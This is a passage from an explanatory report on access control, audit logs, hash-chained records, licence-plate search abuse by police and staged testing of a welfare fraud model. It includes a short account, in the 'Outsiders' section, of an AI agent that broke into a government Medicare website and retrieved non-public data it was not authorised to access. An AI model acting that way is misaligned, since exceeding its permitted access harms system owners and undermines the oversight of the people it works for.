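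The bureau followed its own procedure for approving B's access. But the people who approved the request worked for the department that wanted to grant it, so their approval did not show whether there was a good reason for the access or only an order to provide it. In an executive order, the president had told agency heads to give DOGE "full and prompt access" to all unclassified records and systems. According to Government Executive's *Treasury missed security controls in giving DOGE system access, GAO finds*, a top Treasury official had refused to provide access and was eventually pushed out. DOGE staff later testified that pressing for high-level access was "operating procedure".

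Access control is weakest against abuse by a leader, because every step depends on someone who can refuse. A leader can replace that person, redefine a role or declare a new purpose, and the software will then enforce the new rule just as it did the old one. Two-person approval adds little if both people report to the leader. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Agencies withheld records needed to verify DOGE data safeguards, GAO says* that GAO could not even establish how far DOGE's access went at six other agencies.

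Technical staff can have similar power without any political authority. ANAO found that Services Australia did not effectively monitor "super users", accounts with extensive rights in its benefits and health systems. The agency's own checks caught 115 cases of possible snooping, but its monitoring was weakest for these accounts, whose users could do the most damage. ANAO had raised the problem in the benefits system in 2022–23, and it was still unresolved in May 2025.

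One remedy is a statutory limit, which an agency head can't waive. The US Privacy Act of 1974 restricts how agencies disclose and use personal records, and federal workers and their unions relied on it when they sued OPM in February 2025. FedScoop's *OPM illegally shared millions of employee records with DOGE, federal judge rules* (2026) reports Judge Denise Cote's October 2026 ruling that OPM had broken the law by giving DOGE access to the records of tens of millions of past, present and aspiring federal workers. The government said DOGE needed access to modernise OPM's systems, but Cote found no explanation of why this work required personal information when earlier modernisation had not.

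The ruling shows that a statute can bind people whom internal rules did not stop, though enforcing it in court can be slow. Cote issued a preliminary injunction four months after the workers sued, but the final ruling took 20 months. By then, many of the DOGE staff had left government and OPM had withdrawn their access. Cote has yet to decide on a remedy, and the workers want the court to order the deletion of any data that DOGE extracted. A court acted faster in the case of the Treasury's payment systems, barring DOGE staff from them from 8 February 2025, eight days after B received access to payment data. In April the court allowed access again under specific conditions.

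Some uses of a system can require approval from an independent body before they begin. The EU AI Act requires this for live facial recognition by police in public places. A court or an independent authority must authorise each use, and its decision binds the police. In an emergency, police may start first and apply within 24 hours, but if the request is refused they must stop and delete the results. An inspector should check how often police use the emergency route, because if it covers most searches, most will be reviewed only after they have started.

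A warrant is the strictest version because a judge must find specific grounds to search a particular person or place. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the US Supreme Court held that police generally need one to obtain a week of someone's past phone locations. The benefits office could not get a judge's permission for each of its 1,000 investigations, but it could require outside approval for three rarer actions: searching for a named person without an open case, exporting records in bulk, and changing the access rules themselves. The approver needs a budget and a term of office that the head of the agency does not control.

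The best objection to such limits is that voters elect a government to run the agencies, and a new administration may have good reason to suspect waste that career officials would rather not expose. If those officials can refuse access, they can protect themselves. This is a good argument for letting new leaders examine payments, but not for giving them names, the power to change data, or copies on another agency's computers. The April 2025 court order allowed access with conditions. An outside approver can do the same if they answer within days.

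### Outsiders

Roles and approvals don't stop an intruder who gets in without an account. In June 2026 an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, broke into a Services Australia website that publishes statistics about Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. OpenAI was running the agent internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models, and had asked it to research medical spending. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another government body, then retrieved both public and non-public data from the Medicare site. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and acknowledged that its models had not been authorised to access government sites in this way.

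The damage appears to have been small. Telecompaper's *Australia launches probe after OpenAI AI agent accessed govt portal* reports that the site held non-sensitive statistics and that the prime minister said there was no evidence the agent had reached personal information. Keeping sensitive data off a public website applies the principle of least privilege, since an intruder can't take patient records from a server that doesn't hold any. The benefits office should likewise keep its claim files and fraud scores off any publicly accessible server.

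OpenAI's security team had documented the break-in by 12 August but did not email Services Australia until 10 September, almost 12 weeks after the break-in. The email went to an inbox for tips from the public, where staff found it the next day. The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, judged both the timing and the method of disclosure inadequate. It recommended that the government consider making AI companies report such incidents within a fixed time. It also called for fewer old systems and, where possible, fewer that connect to the internet. The government backed the review's 18 recommendations in November, according to *Australia Moves to Tighten AI Oversight After OpenAI Security Incident* (Ofonagoro, 2026).

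## Keeping records that can reveal misuse

Access control can't stop an investigator who has a valid login, an assigned case and a private reason for opening the file. The benefits office can find that kind of misuse only afterwards, from its audit trail. The best evidence on how well such records reveal misuse comes from Flock Safety's police customers, because journalists and researchers have read millions of their licence plate search records.

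### What to record

| Field | Example from the fictional office | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| User | Investigator 7, signed in with a personal key | Whom to ask about a look-up |
| Time | 12 March, 23:40 | Look-ups when the office is closed |
| Query | File 4417 | Repeated interest in one person |
| Stated reason | Reported income doesn't match payroll records | A reason that doesn't fit the file |
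| Case number | 381, open and assigned to Investigator 7 | Look-ups that belong to no case |
| System version | Model 3, in use since 1 February | Which version produced a wrong flag |
| Output | Flagged | What the official saw before deciding |
| Later changes | Manager 2 cleared the flag on 14 March | Someone doing a friend a favour |

The software can and should fill in every field except the reason, because people leave fields blank or type something false. It should also check the case number against the list of open cases and record refused attempts, because a log of only successful look-ups would not show that a clerk had tried five times to open a neighbour's file.

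Designers of audit records often leave out the system's output. *Leaving the Door Wide Open* (2025), a study of Washington state police records by the University of Washington Center for Human Rights, explains that Flock's audit reports list what each officer searched for but not what the search returned. A detective reading such a report could see that a colleague had searched for one car 200 times, but not whether he had learned where it was.

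The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, and public bodies that use them must keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. For systems that identify people at a distance, such as facial recognition in a crowd, the log must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. The Act doesn't require a stated reason or a case number, so an auditor could be unable to tell from a compliant log whether a search was proper or made for private reasons.

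The six-month legal minimum is also short. The Georgia police chief who followed his former partner's car searched for it over about 13 months, according to The Washington Post, so an agency that kept logs for only six months would have deleted half the evidence before the last search. The benefits office should keep its log for at least as long as a claimant can appeal or the office can discipline an employee, which usually means years.

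A log kept that long is itself sensitive, because it lists everyone the office has suspected. Few people should be able to read it, and the log should record each time someone does. A supervisor knows the work well enough to spot an odd look-up but may be a friend of the person who made it, or may be the abuser, so someone outside the chain of command needs to read the log too. Even professional investigators need checking. In Milwaukee, an internal affairs detective had been investigating a colleague's misuse of Flock. After a separate inquiry found that the detective had misused it himself, prosecutors charged him with misconduct in office.

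### Making changes to the log visible

An employee who can edit the log can erase the evidence, so the office needs a way to notice edits. The usual method is a chain of hashes. A hash is a short string of characters that software calculates from a text, and changing one letter of the text produces a completely different string. For each new entry, the software calculates a hash from that entry together with the hash of the entry before it:

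hash 813 = hash of (entry 813 + hash 812)

If a manager later changes entry 812, its hash will no longer match the stored one. Each hash is calculated partly from the one before it, so the manager would have to recalculate hash 812 and every later hash to hide the change.

Someone with full control of the server can do that in seconds. The office therefore sends the latest hash every evening to an outside body, such as the national audit office. The hash is about 64 characters long and contains no information about claimants. If an auditor recalculates the chain a year later and gets a different hash for any evening, someone has altered an entry from that day or earlier. Estonia protects the access logs of its national health records with this kind of technique.

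The hash shows that something changed but can't restore the original. The office needs a full outside copy to restore it, and this costs more because the outside body must then protect personal data. Neither method helps with an entry that was false from the start or an action the software never recorded.

### How many look-ups to check

Suppose staff at the benefits office make 50,000 look-ups a year, of which 50 are improper, and an auditor picks 100 at random. Each has a 99.9% chance of being proper, so the chance that all 100 are proper is 0.999 to the power of 100, or about 90.5%. The auditor has only about a 9.5% chance of picking even one improper look-up. If an office checks 100 entries every year and finds nothing wrong, that is weak evidence that staff aren't misusing the system.

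To raise the chance to 95%, the auditor has to check about 3,000 look-ups. At ten minutes each, that takes 500 hours and finds, on average, about three of the 50 improper look-ups. This estimate assumes that the auditor recognises every improper look-up on sight. If the auditor wrongly accepts a plausible reason half the time, the number of checks needed rises to about 6,000.

Improper look-ups are rarely random, however. A jealous investigator looks up the same person again and again. The office averages five look-ups per application, so it could have the software list every case in which one employee opened one person's file more than 20 times in a year. Suppose the list has 40 cases, and 39 are difficult claims with an honest explanation. A supervisor can check all 40 in a day. If one investigator made all 50 improper look-ups on a former partner, the rule is certain to flag them at the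 21st look-up, which would come in the fifth month if the look-ups were spread evenly over the year.

The same approach works for other habits, such as searching at night or while off duty, or giving a different case number each time for the same person. *Two Tales of Real-World Flock Abuse*, from Have I Been Flocked, a website critical of Flock, describes 691 searches made from one account at a Georgia sheriff's office. The searches covered only 36 plates, about 19 searches per plate, with only three different reasons given. State investigators say the account's user was looking up people she knew.

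A rule that flags patterns, such as repeated look-ups, misses isolated misuse. If 50 employees each looked up one neighbour once, counting repeats would not find them. The office would have to compare each look-up with the list of assigned cases. It should still check some entries at random, because staff who know the rules can stay just below the thresholds.

### Flock's network and its records

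Flock's software turns each picture of a passing car into text and stores it in a central database. Officers can search by plate number, by make and colour, or by details such as a roof rack or a broken window. They can also put a car on a "hot list" and get an alert when it passes a camera.

A search's reach depends on other agencies' sharing settings. Each agency can keep its camera network private or share it with named agencies, agencies within a chosen radius, the whole state or the whole country. The ACLU, an American civil liberties group, reports that 75% of Flock's police customers share nationally. Shops and neighbourhood associations can also pass their scans to the police, but Flock says these groups can't search police cameras.

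Flock records each search in two reports. The officer's own agency can see the Organization Audit, and every agency whose cameras the search covered can see a Network Audit. Both originally listed the officer's identity and agency, the time, the plate, the number of networks and cameras searched, any case number, and the reason the officer typed. The Network Audit makes Flock's records unusually open to outsiders. Even a small town that shares its cameras nationally holds a record of searches by police all over the country, and researchers can get that record if just one such town answers a public records request.

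### What outsiders found in the logs

In May 2025, 404 Media's *ICE Taps into Nationwide AI-Enabled Camera Network, Data Shows* reported that the log from one of those towns, Danville, Illinois, contained more than 4,000 searches that local and state police had run for federal officers or with a possible immigration purpose. Officers had typed reasons such as "immigration" and "ICE", the federal agency that carries out deportations. ICE had no contract with Flock but was getting the data through local officers who had access.

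In the same month, 404 Media reported that a sheriff's office in Texas had searched nationally for a woman who had ended her pregnancy. The officer wrote "had an abortion, search for female", and the entry appeared in the log of Prosser, a town in Washington state, where abortion is legal.

The University of Washington Center for Human Rights then obtained records from more than 30 agencies in that state, where the law bars local police from spending resources on civil immigration enforcement. At least eight had given the US Border Patrol direct access to their cameras in 2025. The Border Patrol had also searched the cameras of at least ten police departments that had not explicitly authorised it. The researchers could not tell whether Flock had opened those networks or the departments had ticked a box for nationwide sharing without realising what it did. Flock acknowledged a previously undisclosed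 pilot programme with the Border Patrol's parent agency. In Flock Safety's *Ensuring Local Compliance* (2025), the company promised to correct the public record where it had "inadvertently provided incomplete information".

The departments could have found these searches in their own Network Audits before a university asked for the records, but some had never opened the audits. Sedro-Woolley refused the researchers' request because it said it had never run either report, so no records existed. Five other cities refused to release Network Audits partly because their police had not reviewed them.

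Police in Berkeley, California, ran an audit in July 2025 and found that outside agencies had searched the city's data using the terms "ICE" and "CBP", the initials of the federal immigration enforcement and border agencies, according to the Berkeley Police Accountability Board (2026). The board also describes another Californian city where a statewide search setting had been on for 29 of 30 cameras since they were installed, without anyone noticing. Over more than a year, more than 250 agencies made about 600,000 unauthorised searches. The police chief there switched off all 30 cameras, and the council ended the contract.

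The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, found that officers at more than 80 agencies had searched with terms such as "roma" or a slur for Romani people between June 2024 and October 2025, often without naming a crime. The searches covered cameras belonging to thousands of departments, and apparently none of those departments objected. Police in Fairfax County, Virginia, replied that detectives have to use the terms already attached to a case. That may explain some entries, but not the searches that named no crime.

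Logs also expose function creep. In a later analysis, the EFF found that the school police in Buford, Georgia, had run more than 375 searches to check whether pupils' families lived in the district. These made up over half of the force's searches between January 2025 and March 2026, and some covered more than 5,800 networks. Officers at 26 agencies had searched because of noise complaints. Buford's officers openly recorded what they were doing and the school system defended it, but residents could object only after someone had counted the entries.

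All these discoveries depended on officers typing an honest reason for their searches, and many don't. According to the ACLU, the reason field contained only the word "investigation" in more than 14% of 11.4 million nationwide searches, or about 1.6 million. The Institute for Justice's *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (2026) reports that officers entered "cj", "stolen" or "inv" for almost a third of 230,000 searches in Norfolk, Virginia, and that one officer repeatedly typed "la la la la" without anyone noticing. A local group in Joplin, Missouri, told the Post that fewer than 3% of its police department's searches had a link to a criminal case.

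A proper search can also look improper in the log. Police in Davidson, North Carolina, logged one search as "Employment Background". The chief told the EFF that the wording was poor and that the search concerned a possible breach of a protective order, found during a background check. A suspicious entry is a reason for an auditor to open the case file, which can show whether the search was justified.

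### Who found the stalkers, and how late

The officer in Shively, Kentucky, gave a plausible reason for his searches. KSL's *Police officer arrested after tracking ex-girlfriend on Flock camera system* reports that he allegedly ran 2,048 searches between January and May 2026 for two vehicles registered to his child's mother and described the searches as a drug investigation. She was not a suspect in any drug investigation. He allegedly made 241 of the searches between 17 April and 6 May, while a court order protected her from him.

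Flock's audit tool flagged the searches on 24 August, more than three months after they had ended, and police had arrested him by the next day. Flock had introduced the tool in April as an option. The searches averaged about 16 a day, so even a crude rule, such as an alert when one officer searches the same plate more than 20 times in a month, would probably have identified him in the first week of January.

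The table compares his case with four others from the Institute for Justice's lists and the Post's reporting. Most are allegations that no court has tested.

| Where | Searches for people the officer knew | Period before discovery | What brought the case to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little Rock, Arkansas | 28 | 10 days | An audit |
| Milwaukee, Wisconsin | Nearly 180 | 2 months | Victims who checked a public website |
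| Braselton, Georgia | About 600 | About 13 months | The chief's own text message, then the victim's check of the website |
| Shively, Kentucky | 2,048 | January to May, then over 3 months more | Flock's audit tool |
| Jefferson Parish, Louisiana | Thousands | Several years | A reporter's inquiry |

The Little Rock case shows that a timely audit can reveal misuse. Until the summer of 2026, though, most known cases surfaced through victims' complaints, often as part of a wider report of stalking. Victims had to suspect the cameras before they could complain about them. The Georgia woman had a mechanic search her car for trackers three times before the chief told her about Flock in July 2024. He claimed to have looked her up only once, and she learned the full number of lookups months later.

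Reporters then did the auditing in several places. A Washington Post reporter noticed odd search patterns in data from Georgetown, Indiana, and police there arrested an officer. Journalists at the newspaper TCPalm found similar patterns for a Florida deputy who had allegedly searched 300 times for a woman he wanted to date. Neither discovery required secret files, and the officers' supervisors could have run the same analysis earlier.

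Since the Post published its investigation in August 2026, police departments have found many more cases through their own audits. The Institute for Justice's count of all kinds of plate-reader misuse and error rose from just over 140 on 12 August to 279 by December. Misuse itself is unlikely to have doubled in four months. More people were looking, which suggests that the earlier count reflected how few agencies read their logs as much as how many officers broke the rules.

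A log can also point to the wrong person. An Indianapolis officer allegedly used a colleague's login to track his ex-wife more than 1,000 times. In Hall County, Georgia, a deputy without access asked a co-worker to run searches for her, and the log recorded the co-worker. An investigator should check who was on duty and where before accusing an account's owner.

### Flock's defence and its changes

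Flock argues that these cases show that its records work. Its chief executive said in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Flock unveils changes after Post report on police misuse of its network* (2026) that "Flock actually found cops that abused their power". An investor in the company argued that the officers would otherwise have escaped punishment.

The company is right that misuse of its system is easier to prove than most police misconduct, because an officer who follows a former partner in his own car leaves no list of dates and times. But its defence depends on investigators finding most of the misuse. The ACLU (2026) replied that without knowing how many officers misuse the system, nobody can say whether the company catches 95% of them or 5%. An agency could get a rough estimate by asking a trusted employee to make 20 improper searches of different kinds and counting how many the reviewers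 notice.

Flock has changed what its logs contain several times. Flock Safety told its Californian customers that in July 2025 it began to block searches of cameras in the state containing keywords about immigration or reproductive health care. The ACLU says a similar filter in Illinois failed because officers could type "investigation" or even "hehehe" instead. Senator Ron Wyden, who had negotiated such a filter for Oregon, later called the agreement "meaningless". According to van Pelt (2025) in *Flock Decides Cops Can't Be Trusted with Cop Data*, Flock doesn't log the searches it blocks. If so, an officer can try one reason after another without the blocked attempts being recorded.

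In December 2025 Flock replaced free text with a fixed list of offence types, which makes searches easier to count. When RANGE Media, a news outlet, tried to count drug searches in Spokane County, Washington, it had to include misspellings such as "drigs" and "drygs". But an officer can pick an acceptable offence whether or not it's true, and a fixed list also stops officers from carelessly writing down the real reason, which is how the Texas abortion search was exposed. The benefits office would do better to require both a category that auditors can count and a sentence that they can compare with the file.

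That month Flock also removed officers' names, plate numbers, vehicle descriptions and free-text search reasons from Network Audits. Three months earlier, it had advertised its records as "tamper-proof". Flock told customers the change would "protect active investigations and ensure officer safety". The first concern is reasonable, since a list of searched plates can warn a suspect. But when an outside officer searches an agency's cameras, the agency can no longer see whether that officer has looked for the same car 500 times. The pattern would now have to be caught mainly by the officer's own department.

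A less damaging method is to replace each name and plate with a consistent code, so that repeated searches remain visible. Flock's public web pages once used such codes for officers. Van Pelt reports that the company dropped them after the website Have I Been Flocked, which published the criticism, identified some of the officers. Giving an outside auditor the full record would avoid that problem, because the public would see only the results.

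The largest set of changes followed the Post's investigation. In *Flock Updates Privacy, Accountability, Security, and Transparency Safeguards*, Flock's chief executive, Langley (2026), announced that by the end of the year every police search would need a case code and every police customer would have to use the audit tool. Only about a third of Flock's 7,000 police customers had turned the tool on voluntarily. Officers can skip the case code in an emergency, but the system flags each such search for review. Flock will also automatically suspend an officer's access when the officer's search pattern meets the company's criteria for abnormal behaviour.

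The automatic suspension may matter most, because it can interrupt a stalker rather than only record what he did. The audit tool looks for signs of misuse, such as one plate searched under several case numbers. Techlicious (2026) reports that the sheriff of Bibb County, Georgia, credited it with exposing three former deputies. But Flock won't disclose the tool's criteria, because abusers could adapt to them, and no independent body has tested it. Max Isaacs of New York University's Policing Project recommends "a healthy dose of skepticism" and continued checks by people. Flock could show the criteria to an evaluator without revealing them to officers.

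Critics such as the ACLU point out that officers can invent case codes. The title of Collins (2026), *I don’t remember the case number leave me alone*, comes from one officer's bogus entry. Still, a code is more useful than the word "investigation" because a supervisor can look it up, and an officer who enters a false one will find it harder to claim carelessness. Jay Stanley, an ACLU analyst, told the Post that mandatory case numbers would "make lying harder and detection easier" in a department that cares. The benefit will be small if the software accepts any string of digits.

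None of the changes settles who should read the alerts. The alerts go to each agency's Flock administrator, who in some towns is the police chief, and several chiefs are among the accused. Thirteen states require police to audit their use of plate readers, but the requirement doesn't ensure that agencies have enough staff to do so. The Institute for Justice (2026), which is suing Norfolk over its cameras, says the city has too few people responsible for audits to review the records effectively. A town whose chief administers the system should send the alerts to someone the chief doesn't manage, such as a county prosecutor or an inspector general.

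Flock also cut its default storage of plate scans from 30 days to seven. EFF's *Too Little, Too Late* (2026) regards this as the most consequential change. The shorter period limits how much of someone's past an abuser can reconstruct, even if no one reads the log. But existing customers keep their current storage periods, and an agency can store scans for up to a year with approval from an elected official or governing body.

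### The call for warrants

Some critics think better logs don't address the main problem. A lawyer for the firm behind the case lists argues in Institute for Justice's *Public Interest Law Firm Releases New Page Tracking License Plate Reader Abuse* (2026) that reviewing logs would at most catch some offenders "after the fact, when the damage has already been done". The firm wants police to get a warrant from a judge before searching the database. To track a former partner, an officer would then have to persuade a judge that the partner had probably committed a crime.

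Flock answers that it isn't "capable or responsible for mandating a warrant". Christian Quinn, a former police commander in Virginia, told the Post that plate searches are usually urgent and that waiting for a judge could delay the response to a live threat. That is a good reason for an exception in emergencies, such as an abducted child or a car seen leaving a shooting, but a weaker one for letting an officer reconstruct where someone drove last month without anyone's approval.

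Under a compromise, officers could check without a warrant whether a car reported stolen has just passed a camera, but they would need one to look up a named person's movements over several days. This would probably have stopped or exposed most of the stalkers early, since they needed repeated searches of the same plate. Police would still need to keep the log, because a judge can't tell from the warrants alone how many searches officers ran without one.

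### A log that cleared people

Audit trails can also protect staff and visitors from suspicion. Two DOGE team members joined the National Labor Relations Board, the US agency that enforces the law on collective bargaining, on temporary assignment from 16 April to 25 July 2025. They asked for access to all seven of the board's human resources systems, and the board created accounts for two of them. Officials said that neither team member ever collected a laptop or activated an account. GAO checked the sign-in logs for the team members' network accounts and found no sign-ins in that period.

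The finding covers only those accounts and dates. A board employee had told Congress that DOGE staff unlawfully entered the case management systems in March 2025, before the assignment began. GAO left that period to the board's inspector general to avoid overlapping with an existing investigation. Sign-in records also can't rule out that someone looked over a colleague's shoulder, as happened at the Treasury. They are good evidence here because GAO could compare them with the uncollected laptops, which also supported the finding.

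### Logs that people can read for themselves

Estonia lets residents help check for misuse of their records. A data tracker on its state portal lists which institutions have looked at a person's records in connected government databases, and when. Patients can also see who has opened their health records. The person concerned is often best able to spot misuse in these logs. For example, a patient would know if she had never met a doctor who opened her file, but an auditor might see nothing odd.

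Americans have only an improvised way to see who has searched for their plates in license plate reader systems. Have I Been Flocked collects the search logs that some towns release and lets drivers look up their own plates. Victims in Milwaukee and Georgia used it to confirm what was happening. Its coverage depends on which towns answer records requests and how much they black out. When the Georgia woman asked a court for a restraining order in August 2025, the judge refused for lack of evidence, although the police chief's searches were already in the log. A legal right to see searches of her own plate could have given her the proof.

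Telling people when their records have been searched could let a real suspect check whether the police are watching. A law could delay disclosure in open cases and require an outside official to approve each delay, so that a police chief could not hide his own searches by calling them an investigation. A benefits office has less need for secrecy. It could show each applicant the date of every search, the employee's role and the stated reason, and withhold only the entries that would spoil an ongoing investigation.

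## Testing a system and releasing it in stages

An audit trail can show whether staff at the benefits office use the fraud model properly, but not whether the model works well. To find that out without harming thousands of applicants, the office can release the model in stages, a practice called staged deployment.

### From old files to wider use

The first stage is the test on old applications that the impact assessment already calls for. The office must use files kept out of the training data, because a model can do very well on examples it has already seen. This test is cheap and hurts nobody, but it only shows whether the model agrees with past investigators, who may have been wrong. It shows nothing about applicants whom nobody investigated. The result also holds only for the product tested. Campaigners noticed that Essex Police had taken a setting for its facial recognition system from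 laboratory tests of another company's software, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*.

The next step is a trial run that doesn't affect any decisions. The model scores new applications as they arrive, but caseworkers don't see the scores and handle every case as usual. The office learns how many current applicants the model would flag and can compare the model with caseworkers on the same files. The comparison must include a random sample of unflagged applications as well as flagged ones. The office can't learn from a trial run how people will react to the model. Investigators may trust its flags too readily, and applicants may change what they write once they know software reads it.

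In a limited live pilot, the flags begin to affect some applicants, so the office can observe delays, complaints and what investigators do with a flag. The office should randomly assign applications to the model or to caseworkers, so that the two groups differ only in how they were screened. Pilots are poor at revealing rare harm. If none of 1,000 people in a pilot wrongly loses a payment, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3 in 1,000. That would mean 30 people a year once the model screens all 10,000 applications.

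The office can then extend the model one district at a time, comparing results with those in districts that don't have it yet. Once every district has the model, the office will have a comparison only if it keeps sending a small random share of applications to caseworkers. That share also helps the office notice drift.

### What to write down beforehand

Yeung and Li's *From ‘wild west’ to ‘responsible’ AI testing ‘in-the-wild’* argues that testers must state in advance the purpose of a test, the evidence they will use and the results that would count as success. Otherwise, a team that has spent two years on a model will be tempted to call almost any result encouraging. The paper also distinguishes functional performance (how accurately a system does its task) from operational effectiveness (whether this achieves anything useful). A fraud model could rank applications accurately and still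 save no money if the office has too few investigators to open the cases.

Under Article 60 of the EU AI Act, a national regulator must approve a testing plan before anyone tests a listed high-risk system in real conditions. The Act leaves the European Commission to specify what the plan contains, though the fictional benefits office could fit its plan on one page.

| Stage | What the office measures | Compared with | It stops if |
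|---|---|---|---|
| Past data | Correct flags among the 1,000 highest scores | Caseworkers' 250 in 1,000 | The model finds fewer than 300 |
| Trial run | Number of flags, and wrong flags in each group | Caseworkers screening the same applications | The model would flag more than 1,200 a year, or one group's false positive share is over 1.25 times another's |
| Live pilot | Investigations, findings and days of delay | Applications sent to caseworkers by lot | The model causes more wrong investigations than the caseworkers do |
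| Wider use | The same, plus successful appeals | Districts still waiting | A new district does clearly worse than the pilot |

Another office could justify different numbers, but it has to choose them before anyone knows which ones would let the project continue. The plan should also name the person who will stop the test, preferably someone whose career doesn't depend on the model.

A stopping condition can trigger a temporary pause before the evidence of harm is conclusive. Essex Police commissioned two studies of its live facial recognition system. One indicated a possible bias in whom the system correctly identified, and the other found no statistically significant bias. The check came late, since Essex had already used the system 77 times, but the force paused it even though the studies disagreed. It then worked with the supplier on the software, asked for more academic tests, and said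 in March 2026 that it was ready to start again.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam took a welfare model through every stage except wider use and let outsiders examine the results. When someone applies for welfare in the city, a caseworker screens the application and may send it to an investigator, who can demand bank records or visit the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city began designing the model, Smart Check, in 2019 to take over the first screening. It wanted fewer investigations, with a larger share of them finding errors, and hoped to save €2.4 million a year.

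The model was an explainable boosting machine, which adds up contributions from its inputs so that staff can see what raised or lowered a score. It had 15 inputs, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefit claims and number of recorded addresses. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and avoided postcodes because they can stand in for ethnicity. An application that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator. Making scores explainable does not prevent a model from making more mistakes about one group than another.

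The training data were a weak point. They came from about 3,400 past investigations, and city staff had labelled over half of those cases worth investigating. In practice, caseworkers flagged only about 7% of applicants, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. As a rough illustration, suppose half of the training cases were worth investigating, and a score of 0.56 meant a 56% chance that an application was worth investigating. If only 7% of real applicants are worth investigating, the chance for an application with the same features falls to about 9%. The city also admitted that its labels involved subjective judgement.

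In the trial, the city applied the model to applications made between 26 April 2021 and 28 March 2022. Experts reinvestigated the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

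The team ran the same test on its own caseworkers, which public bodies rarely do. Caseworkers made the opposite mistakes and were more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants and women. This gave the city a realistic standard for judging the model, because the manual alternative was also biased.

The city reweighted the training data to correct the model. Among cases labelled worth investigating, it gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western one. It did the reverse among the other cases. This weakened the link in the data between non-Western nationality and being worth investigating, so the model learned less from inputs correlated with nationality. After retraining, the false positive share was almost the same for Western and non-Western applicants, but the bias against men remained.

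Internal tests also suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. On its *Researchworthiness* page (a machine-translated title) in the national Algorithm Register, the city told the public that the model could judge which applications to investigate "better than a staff member". The city had reached that conclusion before any live use.

It then went straight to a live pilot, which ran from June to August 2023, according to Lighthouse Reports. The model screened nearly 1,600 applications, and its flags now had consequences. The number of investigations rose instead of falling, and the share that found something hardly changed. The bias returned in the opposite direction. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men.

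Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold was too low for a population in which so few cases were worth investigating, and that the city could easily have raised it. Nobody has a comparable explanation for the reversed bias. A second trial run of the reweighted model on newer applications, again without consequences for applicants, might have exposed both problems before anyone received an unnecessary visit. The city had corrected the model after seeing the results for the 2021–22 applications, so a good score on those applications was weak evidence of how it would perform on new ones.

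In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, told the city council, "I have decided to stop the pilot." The project's manager, Paul de Koning, had wanted about 12 more months to test and refine the model. The team had planned to judge whether Smart Check was free of bias and whether it performed better than caseworkers, but these criteria left room to argue about how bad a result had to be to stop the pilot. Setting a written limit in advance would have settled most of that argument.

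The pilot also had no comparison group, because the model completely replaced the old screening. According to the Pulitzer Center's account, a person reviewed the same applications, but the register describes employees checking the model's flags, which isn't an independent second screening. So the city couldn't tell how its caseworkers would have treated the applicants of summer 2023, who may have differed from those of earlier years. If it had randomly assigned half of the applications to caseworkers, it could have compared the two methods directly, but putting 1,600 applications through the model would have taken twice as long.

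### Why the fairness measures conflict

Lighthouse Reports published four measures for the original model, before reweighting.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants | Higher for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% | Non-Dutch |
| False positive share | 13.7% | 17.7% | Non-Dutch |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% | Non-Dutch |
| False discovery rate | 39.6% | 33.3% | Dutch |

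All four rows describe the same decisions by the same model. A lawyer for the non-Dutch applicants could cite any of the first three. The city could have responded with the last, since a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be wrong.

The conflict arises because a larger share of non-Dutch applications warranted investigation. The published rates imply about 597 in every 1,000, compared with 470 in every 1,000 Dutch applications. Both figures are far above the 7% that caseworkers flagged, so they don't describe an ordinary applicant's risk. For every 1,000 non-Dutch applications, the model made about 354 correct flags and 177 wrong ones.

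If the city could change only the number of wrong flags on non-Dutch applicants, it would have to cut them from 177 to 137 to match the Dutch false positive share. To match the Dutch false positive rate, it would have to cut them to 104, because fewer non-Dutch applicants had done nothing to warrant investigation, so each wrong flag raises their rate by more. But to match the Dutch false discovery rate, it would have to raise the number to 232, wrongly investigating 55 more people. Cutting wrong flags to 137 would widen the gap in false discovery rates from about 6 percentage points to about 12.

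Lighthouse Reports found this pattern in the real model, where reweighting narrowed the gap in false positives but widened the gap in false discovery rates. A more accurate model can narrow several gaps at once, and a model with no wrong flags would score zero on all three error measures, so Lighthouse Reports slightly overstates the case when it calls such a result mathematically guaranteed whenever the groups truly differ. But no real fraud model comes close to having no wrong flags, so someone has to decide which error matters most.

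Amsterdam chose the false positive share because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly between groups. This choice is defensible, and better for applicants than the false discovery rate, which mostly describes how efficiently investigators use their time. But an honest applicant might prefer the false positive rate. If 137 people in each group of 1,000 were wrongly flagged, a non-Dutch applicant whose file was in order would still have a 34% chance of being flagged, compared with 26% for a Dutch applicant in the same position.

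All these measures also depend on caseworkers' judgments about which applications warranted investigation. If caseworkers were too quick to find fault with foreign applicants, some of the 354 flags counted as correct were also mistakes.

Reducing a model's bias against one group can increase its bias against another that nobody is measuring. The original model was more likely to wrongly flag full-time parents than other applicants, and reweighting by nationality made this worse. The city hadn't checked for this because its bias analysis didn't include whether an applicant had children. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who informally advised the city, had warned that a model could treat migrants fairly on average and still discriminate against migrant women. A test plan should therefore list the groups to compare and the important combinations of them, though each addition requires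 a larger pilot.

### How large a pilot must be

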